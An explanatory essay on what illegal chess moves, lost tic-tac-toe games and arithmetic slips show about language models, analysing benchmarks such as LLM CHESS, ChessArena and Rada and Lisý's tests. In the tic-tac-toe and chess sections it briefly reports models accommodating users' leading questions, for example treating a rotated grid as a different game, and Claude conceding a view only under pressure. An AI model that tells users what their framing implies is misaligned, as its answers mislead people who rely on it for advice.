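An error in the first step can make every later step wrong. Suppose a game begins e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 f1b5 a7a6 b5c6 d7c6. In the last two moves, White's bishop captures a knight on c6 and a black pawn then captures the bishop. The notation doesn't mark captures, so a model can recognise them only by knowing what stood on c6 each time.

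If a model's version of the position omits the final capture, it still has a white bishop on c6, attacked by two black pawns. The model might then play c6a4, which would bring the bishop to safety. The move is illegal because Black has already captured that bishop. Otherwise it would be legal, since it follows a diagonal, the square in between is empty and White's king is safe. It also looks natural, because in the most popular version of this opening White's bishop retreats to a4 one move earlier.

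Many tests give the model the position in Forsyth–Edwards Notation (FEN), a line of text that records what stands on every square, whose turn it is and which castling moves are still available. These tests mostly measure whether the model can read a position and apply the rules, because it doesn't have to work out the position from earlier moves. Tests that supply only the moves also measure state tracking, so the same model can get very different scores on the two kinds of test.

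### Three tests from 2025

In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play 30 games each as Black against an opponent that moved at random. On every turn the model could request the current board and a list of its legal moves, and it had three attempts to give a usable reply. Saplin writes on the project's page that a reasonably skilled person would easily beat this opponent.

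Most models had trouble. Among the 44 that scored at all, failures to follow instructions ended 71.9% of the games played by ordinary models and 24.4% of those played by reasoning models. Another 35 models never finished a game. But OpenAI's o3 won all 30 of its games at medium reasoning effort.

Those failures include much more than illegal moves. Across 76 models, Kolasani and colleagues counted about 75 wrong moves per 1,000, and about 123 replies in which the software could find no valid command. The 71.9% is therefore too high to cite as a rate of illegal moves. Some models fetched the list of legal moves and then chose a move that wasn't on it. Losing track of the board can't explain that, because the legal moves were already in the text the model was reading.

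The list did help. Kolasani and colleagues gave two reasoning models the FEN and tested them with and without access to the list. Without it, Grok 3 Mini's score fell from 63.3% to 36.7% and o4-mini's from 95.0% to 86.7%, counting a draw as half a win. Kolasani and colleagues write in the main text that o4-mini improved without the list, but that comparison uses a baseline in which the model saw the board as rows of chess symbols, a format it handled badly.

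In *ChessArena*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) separated state tracking from the other steps more cleanly. They ran more than 800 games among 13 models, and also had models choose one move in each of 1,000 positions. In one condition, the model received the position in FEN. In the "blindfold" condition, it received only the moves, as a conversation that averaged 47 turns. They tested each condition with and without a list of the legal moves. The table gives the percentage of chosen moves that were legal.

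| Model | Position and list | Position only | Moves and list | Moves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 (reasoning) | 99.6 | 98.0 | 98.4 | 86.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (reasoning) | 99.4 | 85.5 | 98.7 | 68.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking (reasoning) | 99.8 | 90.7 | 97.8 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | 100.0 | 82.5 | 94.7 | 44.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5 | 71.6 | 96.8 | 72.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6 | 68.4 | 98.2 | 77.3 |

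Without the list, all four reasoning models did much worse when given the moves than when given the position. Liu and colleagues read some of the replies and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Doubao tried to reconstruct the board in writing, which became harder as the game got longer. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did slightly better when given the moves. GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move, which Liu and colleagues call lazy and compare to guessing, while Claude seemed to rebuild the board without writing much down. Such guesses can often be legal because openings and common exchanges recur in thousands of recorded games.

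Even with the full list of legal moves, only 80.6% of DeepSeek-V3.1's moves were legal when Liu and colleagues told it to answer without any reasoning. They attributed much of the trouble in their games to replies in the wrong format.

*CHESSQA* (Wen, Tang and Anderson, 2025) used 3,500 separate questions instead of games. The simplest group covers the rules. Some of its questions give a position and up to 15 further moves, and require the exact resulting position. The harder groups cover tactics, evaluation and commentary. Turning on reasoning raised scores by an average of 14.7 points in the models tested with and without it. GPT-5's score rose from 44.0% to 79.3%, and with reasoning it answered 97% of the rules questions correctly.

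The errors that remained look a lot like the one in the bishop example. GPT-5 sometimes put a knight on the wrong square or invented a piece. Wen and colleagues then added a list of the pieces and their squares to the questions for two weaker models. Claude 3.5 Haiku's score rose from 14.5% to 23.5%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 24.1% to 31.0%. The FEN already contained all the information in the list, so the models must have been misreading the positions. One of the 50 tasks is to write out such a list, so the models could have copied those answers. But that task accounts for only 100 of the questions, so copying could explain at most 2.9 points of either gain.

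By the end of 2025, the best models were much better at making legal moves than good ones. In an August tournament on Kaggle, Google's data science platform, most games between leading models ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves, but The Spectator called the play woeful. In December, Epoch AI (2025) reported that no frontier model had reached 40% on its chess puzzles, in which only the best move counts as correct.

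### Forty moves in a row

A legal rate of 99% sounds excellent, but a chess game has many moves. If each move is legal with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of getting through n moves without an illegal one is pⁿ. For a game in which the model makes 40 moves:

| Chance that a move is legal | Chance of a clean game |
|---|---|
| 95% | 13% |
| 99% | 67% |
| 99.9% | 96% |

A model would need a legal-move rate of about 99.975%, or one illegal move in 4,000, to play 99% of its games without an illegal move. At o3's rate of 98.0% in ChessArena, only 45% of games would be free of illegal moves. At its 86.9% rate when given only the moves, 0.4% of games would be.

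These results assume that illegal moves occur independently of each other, which probably isn't true. A model that has lost track of a knight's position may keep making illegal moves with it, which would concentrate the errors in a few games. Suppose every game has 40 moves, and one game in 20 has eight illegal moves while the rest have none. Then 1% of all moves are illegal and 95% of games are clean, but the formula predicts that only 67% are. More generally, if some games are harder for a model than others, the formula underestimates the share of clean games.

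Errors also become more likely as a game leaves the familiar openings, but this has little effect on the share of games with no illegal moves. If the first 20 moves are all legal and the next 20 have a legal rate of 98%, the average rate is 99% and 66.8% of games have no illegal moves, close to the 66.9% the formula gives. So a critic who multiplies out a per-move rate should worry more about whether errors are concentrated in certain games than about when in a game they occur.

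Retries make an even bigger difference. Kolasani and colleagues found an average of 75 wrong moves per 1,000. At that rate, a model would finish only about 4% of 40-move games if the first illegal move ended the game, but about 98% if it had three independent attempts at each move. The real gain is smaller, because error rates differ widely between models and a model that fails once is more likely to fail again. A report that a model "can't finish a game" therefore means little without the number of attempts allowed per move.

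Small samples cause a different problem because they can miss occasional failures. In an extended run of LLM CHESS, o3 at medium effort played 48 games without an instruction failure. A model that failed in 6% of its games would still have about a 5% chance of playing 48 games without one.

### How models from 2026 do

The latest figures, from late July 2026, are second-hand. They come from *ChessBench* (2026), Claude's summary of a public chess leaderboard. A blogger at York University posted the summary with an account of how he got it (*Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*, by jonathan, 2026).

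ChessBench's main measure of legality, "coherence", is the share of moves that are legal multiplied by the share of games without an illegal move. If moves were independent, each legal with probability p, and every game had 40 of them, coherence would equal p⁴¹. The last two columns of the table use this formula to estimate the two shares.

| Model | Coherence | Legal moves | Games with an illegal move |
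|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.915 | 99.8% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.890 | 99.7% | 11% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.810 | 99.5% | 19% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.764 | 99.3% | 23% |
| o3 | 0.716 | 99.2% | 28% |

Assuming longer or shorter games changes the estimates very little. They suggest that in mid-2026 the leading models broke a rule less than once in 100 moves, but still did so in roughly one in 12 to one in four games. The summary doesn't record whether the models saw the position or only the moves, how many games they played or how many attempts they had. None of these evaluations tested GPT-6 Astra, so critics who predict that it would fail at chess may be right, but they have no score to support the prediction.

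Claude argues in its summary that the models lack an adequate internal model of the board, and that everything else follows from this. Its main evidence is a result for an unnamed version of Claude Opus. Only 8% of that model's moves were legal when it played unaided, compared with 73% when it was given a list of legal moves. But an inadequate model of the board doesn't explain why more than a quarter of its moves were still illegal when it only had to copy one from the list. Results from a model with a legal rate of 8% are also a poor guide to models with rates above 99%.

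The summary also attributes the models' weak play to their illegal moves, but its rankings don't fit that explanation well. GPT-5.4 ranks first for coherence but only fourth for playing strength, with a rating of 1029. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks third for coherence and first for strength, at 1149. Grandmasters are rated about 2500 or more, although the two scales may not match.

Finally, the summary calls the deficit "architectural", meaning that it comes from the models' design and not from a lack of data. Liu and colleagues have strong evidence against this. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on chess discussions and reasoning, then rewarded it for good moves. The training did not change the model's architecture, but its share of legal moves when it had no list to choose from rose from 9.8% to 87.6%.

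The blogger writes that Claude first resisted his view of chess and agreed only under pressure, so its agreement isn't independent evidence for that view. The leaderboard's numbers deserve more weight than the accompanying theory.

### Looking for a board inside the network

Researchers have used probes to look directly for the board inside a network. A probe is a small model trained to predict something, such as which piece stands on e4, from a larger network's internal activity. If the probe succeeds on games outside its training data, the activity must contain information about the board.

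Shubham Toshniwal and colleagues found that the right notation made a separate probe unnecessary. They gave a network a chess game followed by only the starting square of the next move, such as f1, and checked whether it completed the move legally. Networks trained on enough games did so with high accuracy, though their training data contained only lists of moves.

In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves from Othello, a simpler board game, and used probes to recover the contents of each square from the network's internal activity. When they altered that activity so that the probes would read a different board, the network's predicted moves changed to suit the new board. This suggests that the network used the board information, whereas a probe alone can find information that a network never uses. In 2024 Adam Karvonen did much the same for chess, with a network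 trained on records of real games.

Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a network with a true model of the board should treat them as equivalent. Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this in 2024 and found that a network could predict legal Othello moves almost perfectly and still fail this test. Such a network has something that works like a board in most games but isn't fully consistent.

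These studies refute the claim that a network which predicts the next token can't represent a board. But the networks were small and learned only one game, so the results don't show that Claude or GPT-5 represents the board accurately, since chess is a tiny part of its training.

### No board, or a board read badly?

An illegal move has at least two possible explanations. The model may have no stable representation of the position, or it may have one but use it unreliably when it writes its answer. Both explanations predict illegal moves, so counting more of these moves can't show which is correct. A better test is to change how the model receives the game or gives its answer, while keeping the position the same.

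In 2023 GPT-4 couldn't finish a game against the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini without making illegal moves, yet GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, a text-completion model from an earlier generation, could beat him. Changing the prompt often helps a model a lot. Willison (2024) describes experiments in which three examples of positions with valid moves greatly improved a model's performance. Three examples can't teach a model chess, so most of the ability must have been there already. Having the model repeat the whole game before each move also helped, and seems to work by helping it reconstruct the position.

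Kolasani and colleagues found something similar when they combined models. DeepSeek-R1 finished only 62.4% of its games when it played alone. When it was one of several advisers to a second model, which followed instructions better and wrote the command, every game finished. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from 73.6% to 100% with the same arrangement. Both models needed help with formatting their answers at least as much as with the chess.

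When Liu and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1 a position and named a square, it identified the piece there every time, and 99.2% of the moves it listed for that piece were legal. When it had to choose its own move, 82.5% of its choices were legal if it was given the position, and 44.6% if it was given only the moves played so far. The samples differ, so the gaps are approximate. But the model plainly knew how the pieces move, and its legal rate fell most when it had to work out the position from the earlier moves.

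The phrase "internal model of the board" is slightly misleading for a reasoning model, which keeps track of much of the board in the text it writes as it works. In that text, it can copy a piece onto the wrong square or leave one out. These errors are still failures of state tracking, but developers might fix them by training the model more carefully or giving it more room to write. The gains from reasoning in ChessQA suggest that developers have been fixing them this way.

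The evidence suggests that a model given the position usually has a representation of the board but uses it unreliably. When given only the moves, many models from 2025 had no dependable representation, because they either made errors in reconstructing the board or did little to reconstruct it. The ChessBench figures are consistent with a representation that is nearly always right, but they can't confirm it.

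### People without a board

According to Claude's summary, anyone who has learned the rules plays legal moves essentially all the time. This is almost true of people who can see the board, though they sometimes make illegal moves, which is why tournament rules set penalties for them. People who can see the board don't have to remember where the pieces are, so the fair comparison is with a model that receives the position on every turn. Even then, most of the models in ChessArena did clearly worse than people.

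In blindfold chess, a player hears each move in notation and never sees a board. Masters can play whole games this way, and in 2016 the grandmaster Timur Gareyev played 48 at once. Most beginners would soon lose track of the pieces, even though they know every rule. If a model working from a list of moves makes an illegal one, that doesn't show it is ignorant of the rules, because many competent adults can't play this way.

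Unlike a blindfold player, however, a reasoning model can reread the whole list of moves at any time and write the board down. With a printed list, a pencil and as much time as they needed, almost any careful adult who knows the rules could redraw the board after each move and hardly ever get it wrong. By that standard, o3's 86.9% is poor.

Critics who cite illegal moves have a strong case if they mean that models are bad at this kind of bookkeeping. Stock control, accounts and long legal negotiations all depend on knowing how things stand after many small changes, and in most of them nothing rejects an impossible entry. An ordinary program can track a chess position perfectly, so a model that could use one could avoid nearly all of these errors. Whether it is fair to forbid such tools is a separate dispute. But the model would still have to recognise that it needed the program, and in LLM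 CHESS some models that already had the list of legal moves didn't follow it.

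## What do lost games of tic-tac-toe show?

Two careful tic-tac-toe players always draw, so whoever loses has made a mistake, and a simple program can find the mistake. The best-known losses by language models come from systems released in 2024, and the strongest models of 2026 rarely lose. Disguising the game or changing its rules is more informative, because it should distinguish models that have learned the rules from those that have only learned familiar games. The best models do fairly well on those tests, while weaker ones can fail badly.

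### Finding the losing move

There are 3⁹ = 19,683 ways to fill nine squares with X, O or nothing, but most can't occur in a game. Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, count 5,478 that can, or 765 if rotations and mirror images are treated as the same position. The program in *Animation, Verification and Visualisation of Prolog Transition Systems with ProB* (2026) goes through all of them in about a fifth of a second.

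To find the value of each position, a program works backwards from the end of the game. A finished game is worth −1 to the player whose turn would come next if the opponent has just won, and 0 if it is a draw. Every earlier position s is worth

V(s) = max over legal moves of −V(s′)

to the player about to move, where s′ is the position after the move. The minus sign is there because s′ is valued from the opponent's side. The empty board comes out at 0, a draw, which *God numbers for Graphs, Games and Groups* (2026) calls a famous result. A losing move is one that takes the player from a draw or a win to −1. Nobody can do this calculation for the whole of chess, where a program often has to estimate whether a move is good.

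Suppose X has taken two opposite corners and O has taken the centre. It is O's turn, and the numbers mark the free squares.

| X | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | O | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | X |

If O takes corner 3, it threatens to complete the diagonal, so X has to block at 7. X then threatens to complete the left column at 4 and the bottom row at 8. This double threat is called a fork. O can block only one of the two squares, so X wins. Corner 7 loses in the same way.

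The four edge squares all lead to a draw. If O takes 2, X has to block at 8, O then has to block at 7, and the players keep blocking each other until the board is full. The losing move, taking a corner, looks sensible because a corner lies on three lines and an edge on only two. A player has to look just three moves further ahead to see why it loses.

### The cases from 2025

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs*, a 2025 forum post, cites repeated losses by OpenAI's o1 in its case that AGI will need new ideas. Another forum user, rohans, reports in *rohans s shortform* beating o1 repeatedly with the same strategy in a single chat while urging it to try something different. The model varied its play, but seemingly at random, and some of its new moves were mirror images of old ones. In the last game, o1 was one move from completing a column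 when rohans ignored the threat and set up another fork. It resigned instead of making the winning move. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did about as badly in a shorter trial. The account links to a transcript but doesn't give the number of games.

This is good evidence that o1 did not learn from its losses during the chat. It is weaker evidence of how well o1 played in general, because a language model continues the text it is given, and a record of repeated losses makes another loss more likely. A test of skill would start each game in a new chat.

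The post also argues that later models passing these tests would be no evidence of progress towards AGI, because developers may have trained on them. That is reasonable for the exact tasks in the post, but it can't hold for new tasks of the same kind, because if failing those would count against a model, passing them must count in its favour.

The other well-known case is a conversation in which nobody played a game. In *AGI Is Not Already Here. LLMs Are Still Not Even Intelligent* (Mind Matters, January 2025), the economist Gary Smith describes telling o1 about "90-degree tic-tac-toe", in which the grid is rotated 90 degrees to the right. A square grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so this is ordinary tic-tac-toe. o1 replied that the gameplay "might remain the same" but that the new perspective could make it a novel experience. Smith then asked whether it would be better to rotate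 the grid right or left, and which would be harder for experts. o1 answered in several hundred words, suggesting a right turn for a more approachable game and a left turn to challenge experts.

*AI can solve math olympiad problems but flunks tic-tac-toe* (2025) reports that Smith also put the question to three other companies' models. In August he asked GPT-5 to rank the rotations by how much they would confuse people. GPT-5 ranked a right turn first, then a left turn, then a half turn, according to Mind Matters (2025). The reason in its output was that a quarter turn swaps rows with columns, which is true, but a player would never notice this on an empty grid.

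Smith concluded that GPT-5 doesn't understand how words relate to the real world (Mind Matters), while a commenter on *chatbot still cant handle tic tac toe* (2025) blamed weak spatial reasoning. A simpler explanation is that each of Smith's follow-up questions implied that the rotation makes a difference, and the models answered as if it did. That is a fault, especially in something people use for advice, but it doesn't show that o1 couldn't picture the grid. One could test that by showing a model a half-finished game, turning the board, and checking whether it still picks the corresponding move.

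### A hundred games against a perfect opponent

*Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (Rada and Lisý, August 2026) reports the best controlled test of recent models. Nine models each played 100 games against a program that searches the whole game and never makes a mistake, so the best possible result was a draw. Each model moved first in half of its games and used high reasoning effort where the developer offered that setting.

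| Model | Drawn | Lost | Ended by an invalid move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 99 | 1 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 96 | 4 | 0 |
| GLM-5.2 | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 91 | 9 | 0 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5 mini | 84 | 16 | 0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 80 | 12 | 8 |
| GPT-5 nano | 76 | 22 | 2 |

GPT-5.4 chose correctly 98.1% of the time in positions where it could have gone wrong. A perfect opponent never gives back a won game, so each wrong choice loses the game, and four losses at that rate imply about 210 such positions, or about two per game. The 98.1% rate is less impressive than it sounds because the model had so few chances to fail in a game that children master.

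GPT-5 mini chose correctly 92.2% of the time at high reasoning effort but 75.8% at low effort. With two risky positions per game, it would lose roughly four games in ten at the lower rate. A person who beats a chatbot on a quick setting may therefore be playing a much weaker opponent than the one in the table.

The ability to draw at tic-tac-toe also doesn't carry over to slightly bigger games. In Connect Four, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten of their games to a strong but imperfect search program, making about ten moves per game on average. Rada and Lisý didn't test people against the same program, so it isn't clear how a casual player would have done.

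Their test predates GPT-6 Astra. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026) tests newer models. In it, Claude Opus 5 won 54 of its 68 games against GPT-5.6 Sol across four board games, including checkers and Four in a Row. But tic-tac-toe was not one of the four, and beating another model doesn't show how close either model came to perfect play.

### Disguised games and altered rules

Tic-tac-toe is so common in training data that a model might draw a game by repeating moves other players made. To test whether it understands the rules or only remembers moves, researchers can change how the game looks without changing the rules, or change the rules and see whether the model keeps playing the old game.

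"Reasoning or Reciting?", a 2023 paper by Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues, tested language models on familiar tasks with changed rules. In one task, knights and bishops swapped starting squares, and the model had to judge whether a short chess opening was legal. GPT-4 did much worse than with the normal setup. Wu and colleagues found similar drops in other tasks, including arithmetic in unusual number bases, although the models often still did better than chance. The models had learned something more general than a list of answers but less general than the full rule. People also make mistakes when a familiar game changes, so a drop doesn't prove that a model is reciting. A better test is whether the drop disappears when the model has more time to think.

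In a conversation that Mind Matters reproduces, the computer scientist Abhijit Mahabal gave o1 a version of chess in which knights and bishops swapped both squares and moves. These changes cancel out, leaving ordinary chess with two pieces renamed, but o1 described them as a new layer of complexity. Mahabal then swapped the shapes of the pieces too, which made the game standard chess in every respect, and o1 responded with 1,406 words that recommended looking for brand-new tactics.

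Rada and Lisý disguised tic-tac-toe more carefully. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game, because the numbers fit into a grid in which every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15:

| 2 | 7 | 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 5 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 8 |

In the fork example, X would hold 2 and 8 and O would hold 5. If O claims 6, X has to claim 4 to stop 4 + 5 + 6. X can then win with 9 (2 + 4 + 9) or 3 (3 + 4 + 8), and O can't take both. A harder version adds 5 to every number, so the target is 30. Another turns the numbers into jumps across a river 15 units wide. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in positions where a wrong choice was possible.

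| Model | Ordinary game | Adding to 15 | Adding to 30 | River story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.1 | 100 | 99.5 | 99.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 95.7 | 100 | 93.7 | 95.9 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 94.9 | 100 | 98.6 | 72.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 95.6 | 99.1 | 99.1 | 70.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 88.0 | 88.8 | 78.5 | 84.4 |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played these disguised versions at least as well as someone reciting memorized strategy could play the original. GPT-5.4 did use more than four times as many tokens per move on the river story as on the ordinary game, but a person would need longer too. Two of the other models coped with numbers but did badly on the story. Rada and Lisý concede that a model that recognizes the disguised game can still draw on remembered strategy. But Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite named tic-tac-toe in only about a quarter of its reasoning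 summaries for the 30 version, and it chose correctly 99.1% of the time.

Nagar and Tan in effect ran a proper version of Smith's rotation test on a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. Rewarding it for good tic-tac-toe moves raised its share of best moves from 8% to about 76%. They then compared its moves on boards that were rotations or reflections of each other and had only one best move each. A model that ignored orientation would always choose matching squares, and this one did so about 60% of the time. Nagar and Tan conclude that it doesn't use symmetry. That may be too strong, because the model found the best move in only 62% of these positions. If its choices on two matching boards were independent, both would be right only 39% of the time. Either some positions are easy in every orientation, or the model carried over part of what it learned from one orientation to another. In either case,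 it hadn't learned that rotating the board doesn't change the game.

Games with unfamiliar rules are harder still. *TTT-Bench* (Mishra, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes ordinary tic-tac-toe and three less familiar relatives. QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, answered 82% of the fork positions correctly in ordinary tic-tac-toe but between 37% and 51% in the other games. Some of that drop may be because the other games are harder as well as less familiar.

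### Thirty-five games written as logic

Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, tested whether models can apply the rules of games, without asking them to play well. They gave four models the rules of 35 games in a formal language, in which a position is a list of facts such as "square 5 holds O". The models had to work out the next position, list the legal moves, or follow several moves in a row, and a program checked every answer.

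The study uses two scores. The per-fact score is the number of facts that appear in both the model's list and the correct list, divided by the number of different facts in the two lists combined. The strict score is the percentage of answers that contain every correct fact and nothing else. Suppose a tic-tac-toe position has ten facts, one for each square and one for whose turn it is. If a model gets one square wrong, its list shares nine facts with the correct list, and the two lists together contain eleven different facts, so its per-fact score is 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. The strict score counts that answer as wrong.

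In a game with more facts, there are more chances for an error, but one error hardly affects the per-fact score. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the four models, averaged 0.998 per fact when it worked out the next position in chess, yet only 85% of its answers were completely correct. The other 15% must have had only about 1% of the facts wrong, on average. The strict score is usually the one that matters to anyone using the result, because the next move starts from the faulty position.

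Across all 35 games, Gemini 2.5 Pro's strict score was 95.6% for one step and 73.4% for five. Five independent steps at 95.6% would give 80%. The longer task was harder than that partly because the model also had to work out the starting position. A few failures were formatting errors. In a game called Battlebrushes, its two scores were both 0.300, so every failed answer scored zero, and Świechowski and colleagues report that it kept misplacing brackets there.

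The researchers also replaced the names in the rules with meaningless ones. They call the resulting drop in scores mild, which is fair for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Its strict score on five-step problems fell to 64.3% with random strings and 52.3% with unrelated dictionary words. But GPT-OSS 120B fell from 38.9% to 7.9% with random strings and 1.4% with dictionary words, so it evidently relied heavily on familiar names.

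One error by a strong model looks like recitation. The written rules of a game called Farmers omit a restriction that common sense would suggest: a player who acquires one kind of goods loses any other kind. Both Gemini models applied the restriction anyway, even though Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the omission when Świechowski and colleagues asked it whether the rules contained mistakes. The study didn't include the strongest models from Rada and Lisý's test, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, so its percentages probably understate what current systems can do.

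### A puzzle that is only hard when it's easy

*How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI's Abilities* (Bhatia, 2026) shows how a model can learn part of a rule. Bhatia trained a small language model from scratch on the 15 puzzle, in which a player slides numbered tiles around a four-by-four grid until they are in order. The training data consisted only of a million randomly scrambled boards, each followed by a solving program's moves.

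On 3,000 new boards, the model reproduced the program's exact solution 2,996 times. It can't have memorised them, since the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements. Bhatia then gave it a board one move from solved. It made a few moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. It did the same with a board already solved. It had assigned its first wrong moves a probability of over 97%.

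Only about one in three million random boards is within 20 moves of the solution, so the training data probably contained at most one. Every example ended with a solved board and a token for "finished", but always after a long series of moves. The model had learned to stop at the end of a solution, but not whenever the tiles are in order.

Something similar may have happened to GPT-OSS 120B at tic-tac-toe. It made 23 invalid moves in 100 games against a weaker opponent, compared with eight against the perfect one. Rada and Lisý suggest that the weaker opponent's mistakes led to positions that are rare in training data. But the other models didn't show this pattern.

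Bhatia's experiment shows that a model trained by imitation can have a near-perfect record while learning a badly incomplete rule. Unlike frontier models, his model was never trained on written rules or with rewards, and it never wrote out its reasoning. Neither his experiment nor near-perfect scores on typical problems can establish how often this happens in a model like Claude.

### One or two games

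A single lost game refutes a claim that a model never loses. With a full transcript, it can also show what went wrong, as when o1 resigned a game it could have won. An anecdote can suggest a better experiment, as Smith's rotated grid does.

One lost game is very weak evidence of how often a model fails. At the rates that Rada and Lisý measured, if a thousand people each played one perfect game against GPT-5.4, about 40 of them would win and could truthfully post the result. Readers who saw only those posts would think the model hopeless. A loss is also only four times as likely from GPT-5 mini as from GPT-5.4, so it is weak evidence of which model was playing.

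A lost game also doesn't show that the model lacked the ability to do better. *Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made illegal moves when asked to solve a sliding puzzle. When the author first asked it how one might approach such a problem and then gave it the same puzzle, it wrote and ran a program that found a correct 15-move solution. The author counts this as a failure too, since a capable solver shouldn't need the hint. That criticism is fair, but it differs from saying that the model couldn't solve the puzzle.

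## What do errors in arithmetic and counting show?

The strongest language models tested on arithmetic multiply long numbers almost perfectly when they can write out the steps, but get most of the products wrong when they must answer immediately. Most of the mistakes that critics quote come from immediate answers. These mistakes are good evidence of how little a model can work out before it writes anything. Whether they count against the whole system depends on how reliably the model writes out the steps or uses a calculator when it needs to.

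### Multiplying without paper

A language model produces each token by passing its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which works on the previous layer's output. If the next token begins an answer, the model has to finish all the computation that token depends on within those layers. A reasoning model can get around this limit by writing out its steps.

Take 127 × 82. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out long multiplication column by column. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, so that a₀ is 7 and b₀ is 2. The partial products in column k add up to

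sₖ = sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over every pair with i + j = k

The answer's digit in that column, cₖ, and the carry into the next column, rₖ, are then

cₖ = (sₖ + rₖ₋₁) mod 10

rₖ = ⌊(sₖ + rₖ₋₁) ÷ 10⌋

where "mod 10" keeps only the last digit and the half-brackets round down.

| Column | Partial products | Carry in | Total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×2 = 14 | 0 | 14 | 4 | 1 |
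| Tens | 2×2 + 7×8 = 60 | 1 | 61 | 1 | 6 |
| Hundreds | 1×2 + 2×8 = 18 | 6 | 24 | 4 | 2 |
| Thousands | 1×8 = 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Ten thousands | None | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The answer is 10,414, and finding it takes six partial products and four carries. A pupil writes the 4 on the right first and deals with one carry at a time. A model normally writes the leftmost digits first. Those digits depend on carries from the columns to their right, so the model has to work out nearly everything before it writes its first token.

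In *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, Sato (2026) had GPT-5.2 multiply pairs of whole numbers without tools and told it to answer with only the integer. It got all 15,876 products up to 126 × 126 right, but then answered 10,314 for 127 × 82, which is 10,414. Carrying 5 instead of 6 out of the tens column would produce exactly this answer, although the answer alone can't prove that the model did so.

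Sato calls 126 the model's zero-error horizon, the problem size up to which it makes no mistakes. Models with the same average accuracy can have very different horizons. Two Qwen2.5 models, with 32 billion and 72 billion adjustable values, both got 98.6% of products up to 99 × 99 right, but the smaller one first failed at 34 and the larger one at 43. The horizon is useful for deciding which answers to use without checking. It is a poor guide to general skill, because a single error among thousands of answers determines it, and rewording the prompt moved the horizon of a 14-billion-value model from 26 to as high as 43.

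### Digits and letters inside tokens

Many models receive digits in groups. GPT-5's tokenizer, the program that turns text into tokens, splits a run of digits into groups of three from the left, and any remaining one or two digits form their own token. It splits 123456 into 123 and 456, and 12345 into 123 and 45. The token 123 therefore stands for 123,000 in the first number and 12,300 in the second, and the model has to infer which from the digits that follow.

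In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of this in how models add numbers. They gave models 100 sums at every length from one to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Without code, every model's accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, and most models got a noticeable share of the 20-digit sums wrong. Two kinds of mistake account for 92.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's errors, 87.9% of Claude Opus 4.1's and 62.9% of GPT-5's. One is misalignment, in which the model adds as if one number had shifted sideways, so its answer to 555555 + 123456 begins like the answer to 5555550 + 123456. The other is a "close carry", in which the model carries from a column that adds up to 9, or fails to carry from one that adds up to 10.

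GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which leaves no short token at the end. Claude Opus 4.1, which seems to group digits the same way, most often misaligned numbers by three places, while Gemini, which seems to treat each digit as a separate token, typically misaligned them by one. Bie and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Singh and Strouse, who used separators to make GPT-4 group digits from the right and found that it added more accurately. This is better evidence that tokens cause some errors, because Singh and Strouse changed the tokens without changing the sums. But models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so splitting every number into digits would not eliminate these errors.

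Errors on close carries look more like random slips. Bie and colleagues found that the accuracy of several models roughly fits the formula for a run of legal chess moves, with each close carry as an independent chance to fail. About one column in five produces a close carry, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. A model that gets 1% of them wrong would get 86% of such sums right, and one that gets 5% wrong would get 46% right.

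Tokens hide letters even more than digits. A tokenizer may split "strawberry" into "str", "aw" and "berry", and the model receives a code for each piece, not its spelling. To count the r's in one pass, the model must have learned from other text how many r's each piece contains (one, none and two), and it must then add them up. If it first writes s-t-r-a-w-b-e-r-r-y, each letter usually gets its own token, and the model can keep a running count. A wrong answer of two is therefore weak evidence that a model can't count, though it shows that the model didn't spell the word out when it should have.

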